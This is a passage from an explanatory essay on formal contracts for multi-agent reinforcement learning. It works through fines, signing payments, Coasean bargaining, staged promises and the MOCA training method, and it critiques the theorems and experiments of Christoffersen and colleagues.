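Banning signing payments can reduce welfare. Suppose contracts may only fine defection, with possibly different fines for the two agents. If the row agent proposes a fine of 1.5 for both, both cooperate and it gets −1. If it instead proposes a fine of 1 for itself and 1.5 for the column agent, the column agent cooperates, and the row agent gets −1 whether it cooperates or defects. If it defects, the column agent gets −3 + 1 = −2, which is no worse than its fallback, so it may accept. No contract of this kind gives the row agent more than −1, so this is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, with a welfare of −3. Without signing payments, the row agent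 can't collect the column agent's gains from cooperation, so it has no incentive to choose the contract that produces them.

### How large must the fine be?

In the proof by Christoffersen and colleagues, an agent that departs from the chosen policy pays a fine of R_max/(1 − γ). This fine can be too small if R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can have. An agent that earns R_max at every step has a value of R_max/(1 − γ), and one that loses R_max at every step has a value of −R_max/(1 − γ), so the two values differ by twice the fine.

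For example, let γ be 0.9 and let all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the fine is 10. One agent, the worker, decides at the first step whether to work or quit, and the choice is permanent. If it works, it gets −0.8 per step and the other agent gets 1. If it quits, it gets 1 per step and the other agent gets −1.

| Worker's choice | Worker's value | Other agent's value | Welfare | Worker's value after a fine of 10 for quitting |
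|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | −8 | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Quit | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Working gives the higher welfare, but the worker prefers to quit and pay the fine. A signing payment doesn't help, because the worker keeps it whether or not it quits. The fine would have to exceed 18 for the worker to prefer working.

Raising the fine above 2R_max/(1 − γ) fixes this faulty step in the proof, because no agent can then gain by being the only one to depart. In this example, a different contract would also work without a larger fine. If the other agent paid the worker 1 for every step it works, working would be worth 2 to the worker, while quitting and paying the fine of 10 would still be worth 0. The original fine is also large enough when rewards are never negative, as in Cleanup when apples are the only source of reward. Values then lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so no agent can gain more than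 the fine by departing.

### Could a bad equilibrium survive after signing?

A fine that deters each agent from deviating alone makes the best joint policy an equilibrium, but the proof requires that policy to be the only equilibrium. Otherwise, the agents might sign the contract and then settle into a worse equilibrium.

Suppose three agents each choose A or B once. Each earns 2 if all choose A, 1 if all choose B, and 0 otherwise. Under a contract that fines an agent only when it alone chooses B, the worse outcome of all three choosing B is still an equilibrium. If one agent switches to A, the other two still choose B, so nobody pays a fine, and the switching agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

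The contract must instead fine every agent that chooses B, whatever the others do, and divide each fine F between the other two. If all choose B, these payments cancel and each agent still gets 1. But an agent that switches to A stops paying F and still receives F/2 from each of the others, so it gets F in total. Any fine above 1 makes switching worthwhile, and A becomes the best choice whatever the others do.

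In longer games, an agent might depart from the policy and pay a fine because it expects to collect fines from others later. A large enough fine prevents this too. An agent that always complies never pays a fine, so it can guarantee itself at least −R_max/(1 − γ). The values of all n agents add up to at most nR_max/(1 − γ), so if n − 1 of them get at least the guaranteed minimum, the remaining one can get at most (2n − 1)R_max/(1 − γ). The difference between the most an agent can get and the least it can guarantee itself is therefore 2nR_max/(1 − γ), and a fine of that size makes compliance the only equilibrium.

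With two agents, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, this general bound is 400, while an agent's total discounted future reward is at most 100. A simulator can subtract 400 from a reward, and in equilibrium it never has to, but an agent outside a simulator might be unable to pay that much. The bound covers every possible game, so fines tailored to a particular game can be much smaller. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any fine above 1 is enough.

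### What a contract needs to observe

A forcing contract must specify the right action in every state, so the proposer has to solve the cooperative problem before writing the contract. In the game Cleanup, a contract that pays for each piece of waste removed can be written without solving that problem first. The forcing contract shows that a good enough contract exists, but it doesn't show much about how agents would find one.

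The contract also refers to every agent's action. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't always require this, because deviations may be detectable from what happens next. In the simplest case, a deviation leads to a state that could not have occurred if everyone had complied. A contract can then base its fines on the states before and after each step. A game with |S| states has |S|² such pairs, however many actions the agents have.

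Basing payments on pairs of states instead of states and joint actions can make contracts much smaller. With 100 states and five agents that each have eight possible actions, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 joint actions per state. A contract over states and joint actions must therefore cover about 3.3 million cases, compared with 10,000 pairs of states. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, leaves games with more agents to future work. In grid games, however, states often far outnumber joint actions, so a full list of state pairs may be longer. The advantage of using state pairs in those games is that nobody has to observe the actions.

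Detection doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has its own alarm, which goes off with probability 0.9 if that agent defects and 0.1 if it cooperates. An agent whose alarm goes off pays the other 1.5. Defecting raises an agent's expected payment by 1.2, from 0.15 to 1.35, but gains it only 1, so both agents cooperate. They sometimes pay after false alarms, but the money goes to the other agent, so each still averages −1. Under the grim trigger, false alarms lowered payoffs even at a lower error rate, because they set off mutual defection.

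The alarms work because they show which agent probably defected. Suppose instead that the contract can only distinguish mutual cooperation from everything else. Let x be what the row agent pays the column agent after mutual cooperation, and y what it pays after any other outcome. Either number may be negative. The row agent will cooperate with a cooperator only if y − x ≥ 1, and the column agent only if x − y ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives 0 ≥ 2, so no such contract can sustain mutual cooperation. Any penalty one agent pays after a defection goes to the other agent, which then has even more reason to defect.

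A third agent with no part in the game would solve this. Both players could pay it 1.5 whenever they failed to cooperate. The transfers would still sum to zero across the three agents, but neither player would profit from the other's fine.

### Do more contracts always help?

Agents that see only part of the state may lack the information to carry out the best joint policy, and contracts may be unable to refer to the events that matter. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version of the work, keeps the original theorem for fully observed games. It also shows that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, for general contract spaces and even under partial observation. This guarantee is weaker, since welfare may remain below W* however many contracts are available.

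The single-proposer theorem helps explain why. Suppose each contract leads to a predictable level of welfare once signed, and the proposer can use signing payments to keep the others at their fallback payoffs. The proposer will choose the contract with the highest welfare, because it keeps whatever is left after the others receive those payoffs. Adding contracts gives it more options, so the highest available welfare cannot fall.

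Without signing payments, the proposer may not choose the contract with the highest total welfare. Suppose two agents get 0 each if the responder rejects, and 5 each under the only available contract. If a second contract is added that gives the proposer 7 and the responder 1, the proposer will offer that one instead. The responder will accept, since 1 is better than 0, and total welfare will fall from 10 to 8. With signing payments, the proposer would keep the first contract, charge the responder 5 to sign it, and take the full 10.

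The reasoning also holds only if the proposer knows everything relevant that the responder knows about its own costs. In the simplified Cleanup game, suppose cleaning costs the responder either 1 or 2.5, with equal probability, and only the responder knows which. A clean river is worth 3 to the proposer. If the proposer offers to pay 1, the responder accepts half the time, and the proposer's expected gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it offers 2.5, the responder always accepts, but the proposer gains only 0.5. The proposer therefore offers 1, the river stays dirty half the time, and the expected gain in welfare is 1. If the rules had allowed only the payment of 2.5, the river would always have been clean and the expected gain in welfare would have been 1.25, so the richer contract space lowers expected welfare in this example.

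When nobody has such private knowledge, a designer has no incentive-related reason to restrict the contract space. Haupt and colleagues conclude that the choice of space is then a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A larger space may contain a better contract, but learning agents must try more contracts, and learn how to behave under each, before they can use it.

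## What happens when every agent can promise payments?

The single-proposer theorem resembles economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people whose actions affect one another will bargain to an efficient outcome if nothing obstructs the bargaining. Suppose an agent's action lowers its own payoff by y and raises another agent's by x, with x greater than y. Both are better off if the second agent pays the first any amount between y and x to take the action. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so any payment between 1 and 2 would work.

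Coase's colleague George Stigler named this the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. According to Medema (2020), economists have never agreed on how to state it, and they dispute how far it applies to real problems. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, give a version with five assumptions: property rights are perfect, contracts are perfectly enforceable, transaction costs are zero, everyone knows everyone's preferences, and the parties are rational. Under these assumptions, the initial allocation of rights affects only how much each party gets. Their experiment suggests that perfect property rights matter little for efficiency.

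A simulator can enforce every transfer and make bargaining free. But the five assumptions do not specify who may promise what to whom, or in what order, and the outcome can depend on these rules.

### Unlimited promises made at the same time

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) studies games in which all players simultaneously make binding promises before they act. Each promise has the form "if these actions are played, I will pay you this much". The amounts are unlimited, and a promise binds even if nobody accepts it. The outcome can be inefficient even though information is complete and contracting costs nothing. In some games that had an efficient equilibrium, every equilibrium becomes inefficient once players can make promises.

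*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with a version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| Row agent, column agent | Original rewards | Rewards after the row agent's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Swerve, straight | 1 and 2 | −19 and 22 |
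| Straight, swerve | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Straight, straight | −10 and −10 | −10 and −10 |

Welfare is highest, at 3, when the row agent swerves and the column agent goes straight, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. But the row agent can promise to pay 20 if this happens. Swerving against a driver who goes straight would then give it -19, which is worse than a crash, so going straight becomes its dominant action. The column agent's best reply is to swerve. The row agent never pays the 20 and gets 2 instead of 1, while welfare falls to 2.

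The column agent can do the same by promising to pay 12 if it swerves while the row agent goes straight. If both agents make their promises at once, going straight is the dominant strategy for both, and they crash.

In a public-good example from Jackson and Wilkie, the same incentives can undo a sensible agreement. Two agents can each contribute one unit of a good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each agent and the second is worth 3. Each agent gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each agent promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing would be at least as good as holding back, whatever the other did.

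However, each agent can do better by promising the other a huge payment if it contributes itself, which ensures that it won't, and slightly more than 1 if the other contributes. The other agent then contributes alone, because it ends up with slightly more than 0. The agent that made the promise gets almost 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than the 2 it gets from mutual contribution, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

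With two agents, this works against any fixed promise the other has made, because an agent can also promise to hand back whatever the other pays it. Each agent can therefore secure a payoff of almost 3, but their combined payoff can never exceed 4, so no fixed pair of promises that leads both to contribute is stable.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, both agents can cooperate if each promises to pay 1 for the other's cooperation. These promises are stable, but only just. An agent that instead defects and pays the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate gets just under the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 0.5 instead of 0, this deviation would be profitable.

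Jackson and Wilkie find that promises lead to efficiency in some commons games and some models of price competition, but not in games where agents contribute voluntarily to a public good. The results are more favourable with three or more agents. One difference is that an agent can't cancel a promise between two others by handing the money back.

Under the single-proposer rule, the column agent in Chicken could reject a contract that left it worse off. When both agents can promise payments, it cannot reject the other agent's promise, because promises take effect as soon as they are made.

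### Small promises in stages

One remedy is to let each agent cancel all the promises after seeing them. Geffner and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it would let agents void contracts that are supposed to bind. They propose a procedure that achieves nearly the same outcomes without cancellation:

1. Each agent promises payments for particular outcomes. For any one outcome, it may add at most a small amount δ to its earlier promises. The money can go to another agent or be destroyed.
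2. The promises become public and binding.
3. The agents vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes to stop, the promises made so far stay in force and the agents play the game.

In Chicken, the row agent has to promise more than 11 in total before going straight becomes its dominant action. If promises are capped at 1 per round, that takes 12 rounds, and the column agent can end the process after the first round.

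Geffner and colleagues use a game with two actions, A and B, to show how agents can safely build up a large payment. Each agent gets 0 if both choose A and −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, the row agent gets 10 and the column agent gets −3. Welfare is highest at (B, B), but A is the column agent's dominant action, so the only equilibrium is (A, A).

With unlimited promises, the row agent could force the column agent into (B, B) on bad terms. It could promise to pay the column agent slightly more than 2 for (A, A), which makes B the row agent's dominant action, and slightly more than 1 for (B, B). The column agent would then choose B and get slightly more than −2, down from 0 without the promises. With a promise of 1.1 for (B, B), for example, the column agent would get −1.9 by choosing B and −2 by choosing A.

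With a cap of 1 per round, the row agent instead promises 1 for (B, B) in each of six rounds.

| After round | Rewards at (B, B) (row agent, column agent) | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and −3 | the column agent prefers A whatever the row agent does |
| 1 | 9 and −2 | (B, B) becomes an equilibrium, though the column agent is indifferent |
| 2 | 8 and −1 | the column agent now strictly prefers B if the row agent chooses B |
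| 3 | 7 and 0 | the column agent does as well at (B, B) as at (A, A) |
| 4 | 6 and 1 | both agents do better at (B, B) than at (A, A) |
| 5 | 5 and 2 | the column agent's share grows |
| 6 | 4 and 3 | the agents stop and both choose B |

If either agent departs from this plan, they stop immediately and play (A, A), the punishment equilibrium. The cap keeps this threat credible. If only one agent switches from A to B, it loses 2, and one round of promises can at most cancel that loss, even if both agents promise the full amount allowed. So (A, A) is still an equilibrium after any single round, and an agent that departs from the plan gets no more than 0.

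The threat is credible in the sense of subgame perfection, but carrying it out can be wasteful. If the row agent withholds its sixth payment, both agents are supposed to play (A, A) and get 0, even though (B, B) is also an equilibrium at that point and would give them 5 and 2. Agents that could renegotiate might skip the punishment, and the row agent would then have no reason to make the last payment.

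The general theorem applies to any finite one-shot game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium. If a division of the highest possible welfare gives every agent strictly more than it gets in that equilibrium, then for some cap δ the staged game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. Agents that can destroy money but not transfer it can still reach any outcome of the original game that all of them strictly prefer to the Nash equilibrium. The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/δ, so smaller caps mean longer negotiations.

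"Non-degenerate" excludes equilibria that a tiny promise could undo. When each agent plays a single action, this requires that every agent would strictly lose by switching. Geffner and colleagues give an example that fails this condition. Both agents get 5 in equilibrium, but the row agent would also get 5 by switching to another action. It can break the tie by promising to destroy a tiny amount of its own reward at the equilibrium and to pay the other agent a tiny amount at one other outcome. Play then moves to an outcome worth 9 to the row agent and 2 to the other. The best joint outcome gives 6 to each, but the row agent has no reason to wait for it. Raising the equilibrium payoffs from 5 to 5.5 restores the result if the cap is below 0.25.

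The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but agents may not find it. In the A-and-B game, making no promises and playing (A, A) is also an equilibrium of the staged game. Agents may also disagree about which division to aim for, since the theorem allows both (6, 1) and (1, 6). Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division for when agents have no explicit agreement, and point out that bad equilibria can't be much worse than the original ones because anyone can stop after the first small promises. They also cite evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives align. But independent learners can't be relied on to do this, since they ended up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even though a better equilibrium was available.

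### Letting each agent set the other's price

A designer can also restrict the form of the promises, as in Hal Varian's 1994 compensation mechanism. Suppose one agent loses x²/2 in reward by cleaning an amount x of a river, and a second agent gains 6x − x²/2. Total reward is highest at x = 3, where the first agent's marginal loss equals the second's marginal gain.

Both agents first name a price per unit. The cleaner receives the price the other agent named, and the other agent pays the price the cleaner named. The cleaner also pays a small penalty if the two prices differ. It then decides how much to clean.

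The cleaner's announcement affects its own payoff only through the penalty, so it names the price it expects the other agent to name. The other agent can't change what it pays per unit, but its announcement determines how much the cleaner does. It therefore names the price that leads the cleaner to do the amount it wants, given what it pays per unit. These choices are consistent only at a price of 3, where the cleaner cleans 3 units and each agent gains 4.5. If the other agent named 2 instead, the cleaner would clean only 2 units, and the other agent would still pay 3 for each and gain only 4.

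The agents must know each other's costs and benefits well enough to predict these announcements, and they must be unable to make any other promises. Jackson and Wilkie argue that such schemes reach efficiency because they limit the contracts agents can offer, and that agents given a wider choice would have a strict incentive to use it.

### When the right to propose changes hands

Agents could also take turns proposing. The single-proposer theorem still holds if the same agent proposes repeatedly, but Christoffersen and colleagues argue that it can fail if a second agent may also propose, because the first agent might steer the game to protect its bargaining position.

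The example is a repeated version of the running Prisoner's Dilemma. The row agent keeps the right to propose as long as the pair plays (C, D), where it cooperates and the column agent defects. After any other outcome, the column agent proposes from then on. As the proposer, the column agent takes all the gains and gets 0 per round, leaving the row agent with −2.

To keep its right, the row agent offers a contract that forces (C, D). After payments, the row agent gets −2 + ε per round and the column agent gets −1 − ε. If the column agent rejects, it gets −2 from one round of mutual defection and 0 afterwards, so it accepts if (−1 − ε)/(1 − γ) is at least −2. The agents' combined reward is then −3 per round instead of the −2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

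The row agent has a better offer than the one in the example. Let γ be 0.2, so that ε can be at most 0.6 and the contract that forces (C, D) is worth −1.4/0.8 = −1.75 to the row agent. If the row agent instead offered one round of mutual cooperation without a signing payment, it would get −1 in that round and −2 in every later one, which is worth −1.5. The column agent would get −1 in total instead of −2. Both would be better off, so the contract that forces (C, D) is not an equilibrium offer.

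Changing the proposer need not cause harm if an agent proposes before every move and signing payments are unrestricted. The current proposer still has an incentive to maximize total reward, including reward from rounds when another agent will propose.

The concern is more justified when agents compete for the right to propose before any contract binds them. In the one-step Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer ends up with 0 and the responder with −2. Suppose each agent can first give up 0.8 in reward to race for this right. An agent that races alone wins, and otherwise a coin toss decides. If neither races, each expects −1. If only one races, it gets −0.8 and the other gets −2. If both race, each expects −1.8. Racing is the dominant action, so both race and together waste 1.6 of the 2 they gain from the contract.

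### Who should commit first?

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) compares different orders of commitment in games where one agent advises another. The sender sees the state of the world and sends a message, which costs nothing and may be misleading. The receiver then chooses an action. Before the state is known, the agents can promise payments that depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which somebody verifies afterwards. For example, a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective might promise a refund, which makes the advice to buy it more credible. Promised money can go to the other agent or be destroyed.

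One game has two equally likely states. In the first, action 0 gives the sender and the receiver 4 each, and action 1 gives them nothing. In the second, action 0 gives 4 to the sender only, and action 1 gives 2 to the receiver only. Without promises, the receiver always chooses action 0, and expected welfare is 6, the highest possible.

If both agents commit simultaneously, welfare can fall to 5. The sender promises to destroy 5, and the receiver promises to destroy 12, if the receiver chooses action 0 in the second state. The sender then honestly recommends action 1 in that state, and the receiver follows it. Neither destroys anything, but the sender's expected reward falls from 4 to 2, while the receiver's rises from 2 to 3.

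The sender can't profitably withdraw its promise because the receiver's promise would still apply. If the receiver then ignored all messages, it would choose action 1 in both states rather than risk destroying 12, and the sender would get nothing. Paying the receiver enough to choose action 0 every time would cost the sender more than the 4 it would gain.

In a second game, the sender and receiver always prefer different actions, and their preferences depend on which of two equally likely states occurs. The sender gets 3 from its preferred action, and the receiver gets 2 from its own. Expected welfare reaches its maximum of 3 only if the receiver always chooses the action the sender prefers. If the receiver ignores the messages, expected welfare is 2.5. The table applies Geffner's results to both games.

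| Who commits first | Expected welfare in the first game | Expected welfare in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 6 in the best equilibrium, 5 or less in the worst | 2.5 at most |
| Sender | 6 in every equilibrium | 2.5 in every equilibrium |
| Receiver | from 2 to 6 | from 2.5 to 3 |

If the sender commits first, welfare never falls below what the best fixed action would give, but the agents may not be able to make full use of the sender's information. If the receiver commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but there may also be very bad ones. The better order depends on whether we can expect the agents to settle on a good equilibrium. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, in general two-player games, taking turns to offer payments allows more efficient equilibria of a certain type than making the offers simultaneously.

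### Staying out of the agreement

So far, every agent has taken part in the negotiations. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that a truly voluntary agreement requires an earlier stage in which each agent decides whether to join the bargaining. In their public-goods model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs can eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

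Suppose that cleaning a river costs 3 in total and is worth 2 to each of three agents. If all three take part, they share the cost and each gains 1. If one stays out, the other two still gain 0.5 each by cleaning, while the third gains 2 without contributing. No agent would clean the river alone.

If the agents can't coordinate on who stays out, each may decide at random whether to take part. In one equilibrium, each takes part with probability 1/2, so the river gets cleaned only half the time. If taking part lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1, the highest equilibrium probability of taking part in this random way drops to about 0.36, and the river gets cleaned about 30 per cent of the time.

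Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, find that two players always reach an efficient outcome in their model of contract negotiations, whether or not participation is compulsory. With more than two players and voluntary participation, in some situations every equilibrium they consider is inefficient, typically because too little of a public good is produced. Excluding those who stay out does not always solve this. For goods that allow exclusion, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) show that some agents may profit by staying out while others pay for the good, then negotiating access.

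Under the single-proposer theorem, agents can't free-ride because one refusal cancels the contract for everyone. This works only if the remaining agents can't sign a contract among themselves. In the river example, two agents would gain 0.5 each by doing so, and a third agent that expects this has good reason to refuse. Ellingsen and Paltseva suggest changing who owns the right to act. For instance, if using the river requires an asset that the group owns collectively, an agent can't stay out of the agreement and still benefit from it.

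## Can agents learn to propose, accept and respond to contracts?

The theorems about contracts assume that every agent can predict how the others will behave once a contract is in force. Learning agents can't do this at first. They have to learn which contracts to propose and accept, and they can't do either well until they have made some progress in learning how to behave under a contract. For example, a contract that pays for cleaning a river benefits nobody until some agent has learned to clean.

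### Judging a contract before anyone can use it

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, suppose two untrained agents each cooperate half the time, with or without a contract. Without one, each averages −1.5. With the 1.5 fine for defecting, each still averages −1.5 because the fines it pays and receives cancel out on average. The contract therefore appears to have no benefit at this stage. If a responder must also pay 0.5 to sign, it averages −2 by accepting and −1.5 by rejecting, so it learns to reject.

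After enough practice, the agents would each get −1 under the fine and −2 without it, so accepting would be worthwhile even with the signing payment. But they can learn this only by playing under the contract many times, and an agent that has learned to reject it never gets that practice. Agents that play mostly without a contract also learn to defect in the original game, and a neural network that has rarely been trained with the fine may well defect under the contract too. Both agents then get −2 with or without the contract.

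The proposer can go wrong in a similar way. In the simplified Cleanup game, cleaning the river lowers one agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Suppose the second agent proposes a payment for each cleaning, and the cleaner at first cleans in one round out of five, regardless of what it earns.

| Payment offered per cleaning | Proposer's average gain per round at first | Proposer's gain per round once the cleaner has learned to respond |
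|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.38 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

At first, the proposer does best by offering nothing. If it learns this before the cleaner has learned to respond to payment, the cleaner always loses by cleaning, so it stops. After that, the proposer gains nothing from any offer. An offer of 1.1 would eventually earn it 1.9 per round, but only if it kept making the offer, without any gain, until the cleaner tried cleaning again and learned that it gained by doing so.

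Agents also get much less practice at negotiating than at playing. Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the code behind the experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, recommends 10 million training steps and episodes of 1,000 steps for the longer games. With these settings, an agent would take 10 million actions, but the group would negotiate only 10,000 times, once per episode. The only feedback on each negotiation would be the episode's total reward, which is noisy.

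### Learning to behave first and to negotiate afterwards

Christoffersen and colleagues deal with this by splitting training into two parts, a method they call Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). It borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a single network on many mixtures of goals and gives it the current mixture as an input. MOCA uses the contract as this input, so an agent's policy is π(a | s, θ), the probability of action a in state s when contract θ is in force.

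In the first phase, the training program draws a contract at random from the contract space at the start of each episode and imposes it on the agents. The agents see its terms and train on their own rewards plus the transfers, R + θ. Because they can't refuse, they also gain experience with contracts they would reject. A payment of 0 is equivalent to no contract, so a range of payments that starts at 0 also prepares them to act after a rejection.

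In the second phase, MOCA freezes these policies and trains only the proposals and the votes. One agent proposes a contract, the others accept or reject it, and the agents play out the episode using the frozen policies. Because behaviour no longer changes, each contract's average value stays the same throughout the phase. The proposer now learns from the right-hand column of the table above.

Because the agents' policies are frozen after the first phase, the second phase finds a good contract for the behaviour they have already learned, which may differ from the contract that would be best if they trained under it alone. The first phase spreads training over the whole contract space, including contracts no proposer would choose, and the agents can't correct a poor response later. MOCA also doesn't guarantee that they learn well under any particular contract. If the agents have settled on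 the worse of two equilibria under some contract, the second phase uses that outcome as the contract's value.

### Why only some of the agents vote

A contract normally needs everybody's consent, which makes voting hard to learn in larger groups. With eight agents, one proposes and seven respond. If each responder accepts at random half the time, all seven accept in only one negotiation out of 128. A responder's vote changes the outcome only when the other six accept, which happens in one negotiation out of 64. In the other 63, the responder gets the same result whether it accepts or rejects, so it learns nothing about the contract.

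MOCA therefore draws a small number, ν, of accepting agents and counts only their votes. Christoffersen and colleagues set ν to 2, so each voter's decision matters half the time at the start of training, however large the group is.

This shortcut weakens the veto on which the single-proposer theorem relies. Suppose a contract would hurt one of the seven responders and benefit the other six. Two randomly drawn voters would not include the harmed responder 5/7 of the time, so the contract would pass with about 71 per cent probability even if everybody voted in their own interest. The risk is small when a contract treats all agents alike, since whatever benefits two of them then tends to benefit the rest, but it is larger in games where agents have different roles.

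### Contracts with one number left blank

In these experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues specified by hand which events would trigger a payment in each game, and the proposing agent chose only the amount.

In Cleanup, the other agents pay an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes. In Harvest, an agent that takes an apple from a sparse patch pays the others up to 10. The third long game simulates cars and an ambulance approaching a traffic merge, and the ambulance pays the cars according to how far behind it they are when it gets through. The two one-step games in the main set are the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the contract fines defection, and Public Goods, where payments depend on how much each agent contributes to a common pot.

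An apple in Cleanup is worth 1, so at the maximum payment an agent must remove five pieces of waste to earn as much as it would from one apple. If it can remove one piece per step, cleaning earns more than looking for apples whenever it would find fewer than one apple every five steps. Agents therefore eat apples when they are plentiful, and cleaning earns more again when the river gets dirty and apples become scarce. In a group of eight, each of the other seven agents pays less than 0.03 per piece removed.

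The range in Harvest is much wider than it needs to be. An apple is worth 1 there too, so any transfer above 1 makes taking a sparse apple an immediate loss. Nine tenths of the range has much the same effect, so a proposer that picks a number at random will probably pick one that works. Finding the right events is harder because it requires knowing that apples regrow slowly in sparse patches and defining "sparse" accordingly, which the researchers did here.

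Hand-designed payments may also be wasteful. Ivanov and colleagues had an outside party subsidise cooperation in the Coin Game, either with hand-coded payments inspired by the approach of Christoffersen and colleagues or with payments computed for each situation. For the same total subsidy, the hand-coded payments led to significantly lower welfare.

None of these one-number contracts includes a separate signing payment, so the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions. A proposer that can't charge the others for signing may prefer a contract that gives it a larger share of a smaller total. Good results in these experiments therefore support the general idea of contracting but don't test the theorem.

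### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents and repeated each experiment five times. They compared MOCA with four alternatives:

- separate training, in which each agent maximises its own reward and there are no contracts;
- joint training, in which a single controller chooses everybody's actions to maximise total reward;
- gifting, in which agents can give each other reward during play but can't promise it in advance;
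- direct contract training, in which agents learn to propose, vote and act all at once.

Comparing MOCA with separate training shows whether contracts help. MOCA and direct contract training use the same contracts, so comparing them shows whether MOCA's two phases help.

In most of these settings, MOCA reached higher welfare than separate training, and in some of the longer games it also beat joint training. Christoffersen and colleagues published the results as bar charts without a table of numbers, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them. There were also only five runs, and if two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five paired comparisons one time in 16. The paper also gives conflicting amounts of training for the longer games, 10 million steps in the text and 5 million in a figure caption.

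MOCA's advantage did not extend to Harvest with two agents. One possible reason is that two agents pick fewer apples than eight, so the orchard may survive without restraint and a contract would help little. The size of the payments may also have mattered. Under the harshest contract, one careless bite in a pair transfers 10 units of reward, the value of ten apples, from the eater to the other agent, whereas in a group of eight each of the others receives only about 1.4. Early in training, when careless bites are common, these larger payments could make it harder for an agent in a pair to distinguish the effect of its own actions from that of the other agent's payments.

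In Public Goods, direct contract training did better than MOCA. The game lasts a single step and the agents quickly learn how to respond to a contract, so MOCA's two phases help little, while the disadvantage of freezing remains.

A worked version of the game shows how large that drawback could be. Suppose each agent can put up to 1 into a pot, which grows by 20 per cent and is divided equally. With eight agents, a contribution of 1 returns only 0.15 to the agent that makes it, so a contract has to add more than 0.85 to make contributing worthwhile. If the first phase draws payments evenly between 0 and 1.2, agents do best by contributing nothing in about 71 per cent of the draws. The network then has to learn to switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything at 0.85, mostly from examples below that threshold. With two agents the threshold is 0.4, and only a third of the draws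 fall below it. Direct training can concentrate on the payments that agents propose.

Christoffersen and colleagues also included Stag Hunt, a game in which the obstacle to cooperation is lack of trust rather than the temptation to defect. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does so more than three quarters of the time. Two learners that start by choosing at random therefore drift towards hare, although both would score higher if they hunted stag together.

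A contract under which a hare hunter pays the other hunter f lowers this threshold from 3/4 to (3 − f)/4. Stag becomes the better choice whatever the other hunter does only if f exceeds 3, but learners that start at random need only a threshold below one half, which any f above 1 achieves. A contract can therefore work for learning agents without making cooperation dominant, as long as it changes the direction in which they start to learn. Such a contract is less reliable than one with f above 3, because agents that start out more suspicious will still end up hunting hare.

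### Why beating joint training is not the same as reaching the optimum

In principle, separate agents should not be able to outperform a jointly trained controller, because a single controller can carry out any combination of actions that they can and has no conflicting interests to reconcile. If agents with contracts collect more reward than the controller, its training must have failed to find the best policy available to it.

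A controller that chooses every agent's actions may have trouble learning. With eight agents and eight possible actions each, it faces 8⁸ joint actions, almost 17 million, at every step. It also has to work out which joint actions led to a reward that may arrive much later. In Cleanup, the controller gets no reward when an agent removes waste, so it has to connect the cleaning with apples that appear later in a different part of the map.

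A contract probably makes it easier to learn that cleaning is useful, because the cleaner receives up to 0.2 as soon as it removes a piece of waste and doesn't have to wait for the apples. The controller would get no such early signal even if the contract applied to it, since the payments sum to zero and cancel out of the total reward. Some of MOCA's advantage over joint training may therefore come from the information that the designers put into the contract, and would remain even if the agents had no conflict of interest.

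Joint training is thus a benchmark for what one learning method achieved with a given amount of training. Suppose it reaches a total of 600 apples in some game, MOCA reaches 700, and the best possible policy would reach 1,500. MOCA outperforms joint training, but its agents collect less than half of what they could. We can check whether agents reach the maximum in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is a welfare of −2. The maximum is much harder to calculate in Cleanup and Harvest, and the SocialJax results for Cleanup suggest that a cooperative baseline can fall far short of it.

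### Calculating the contract instead of negotiating it

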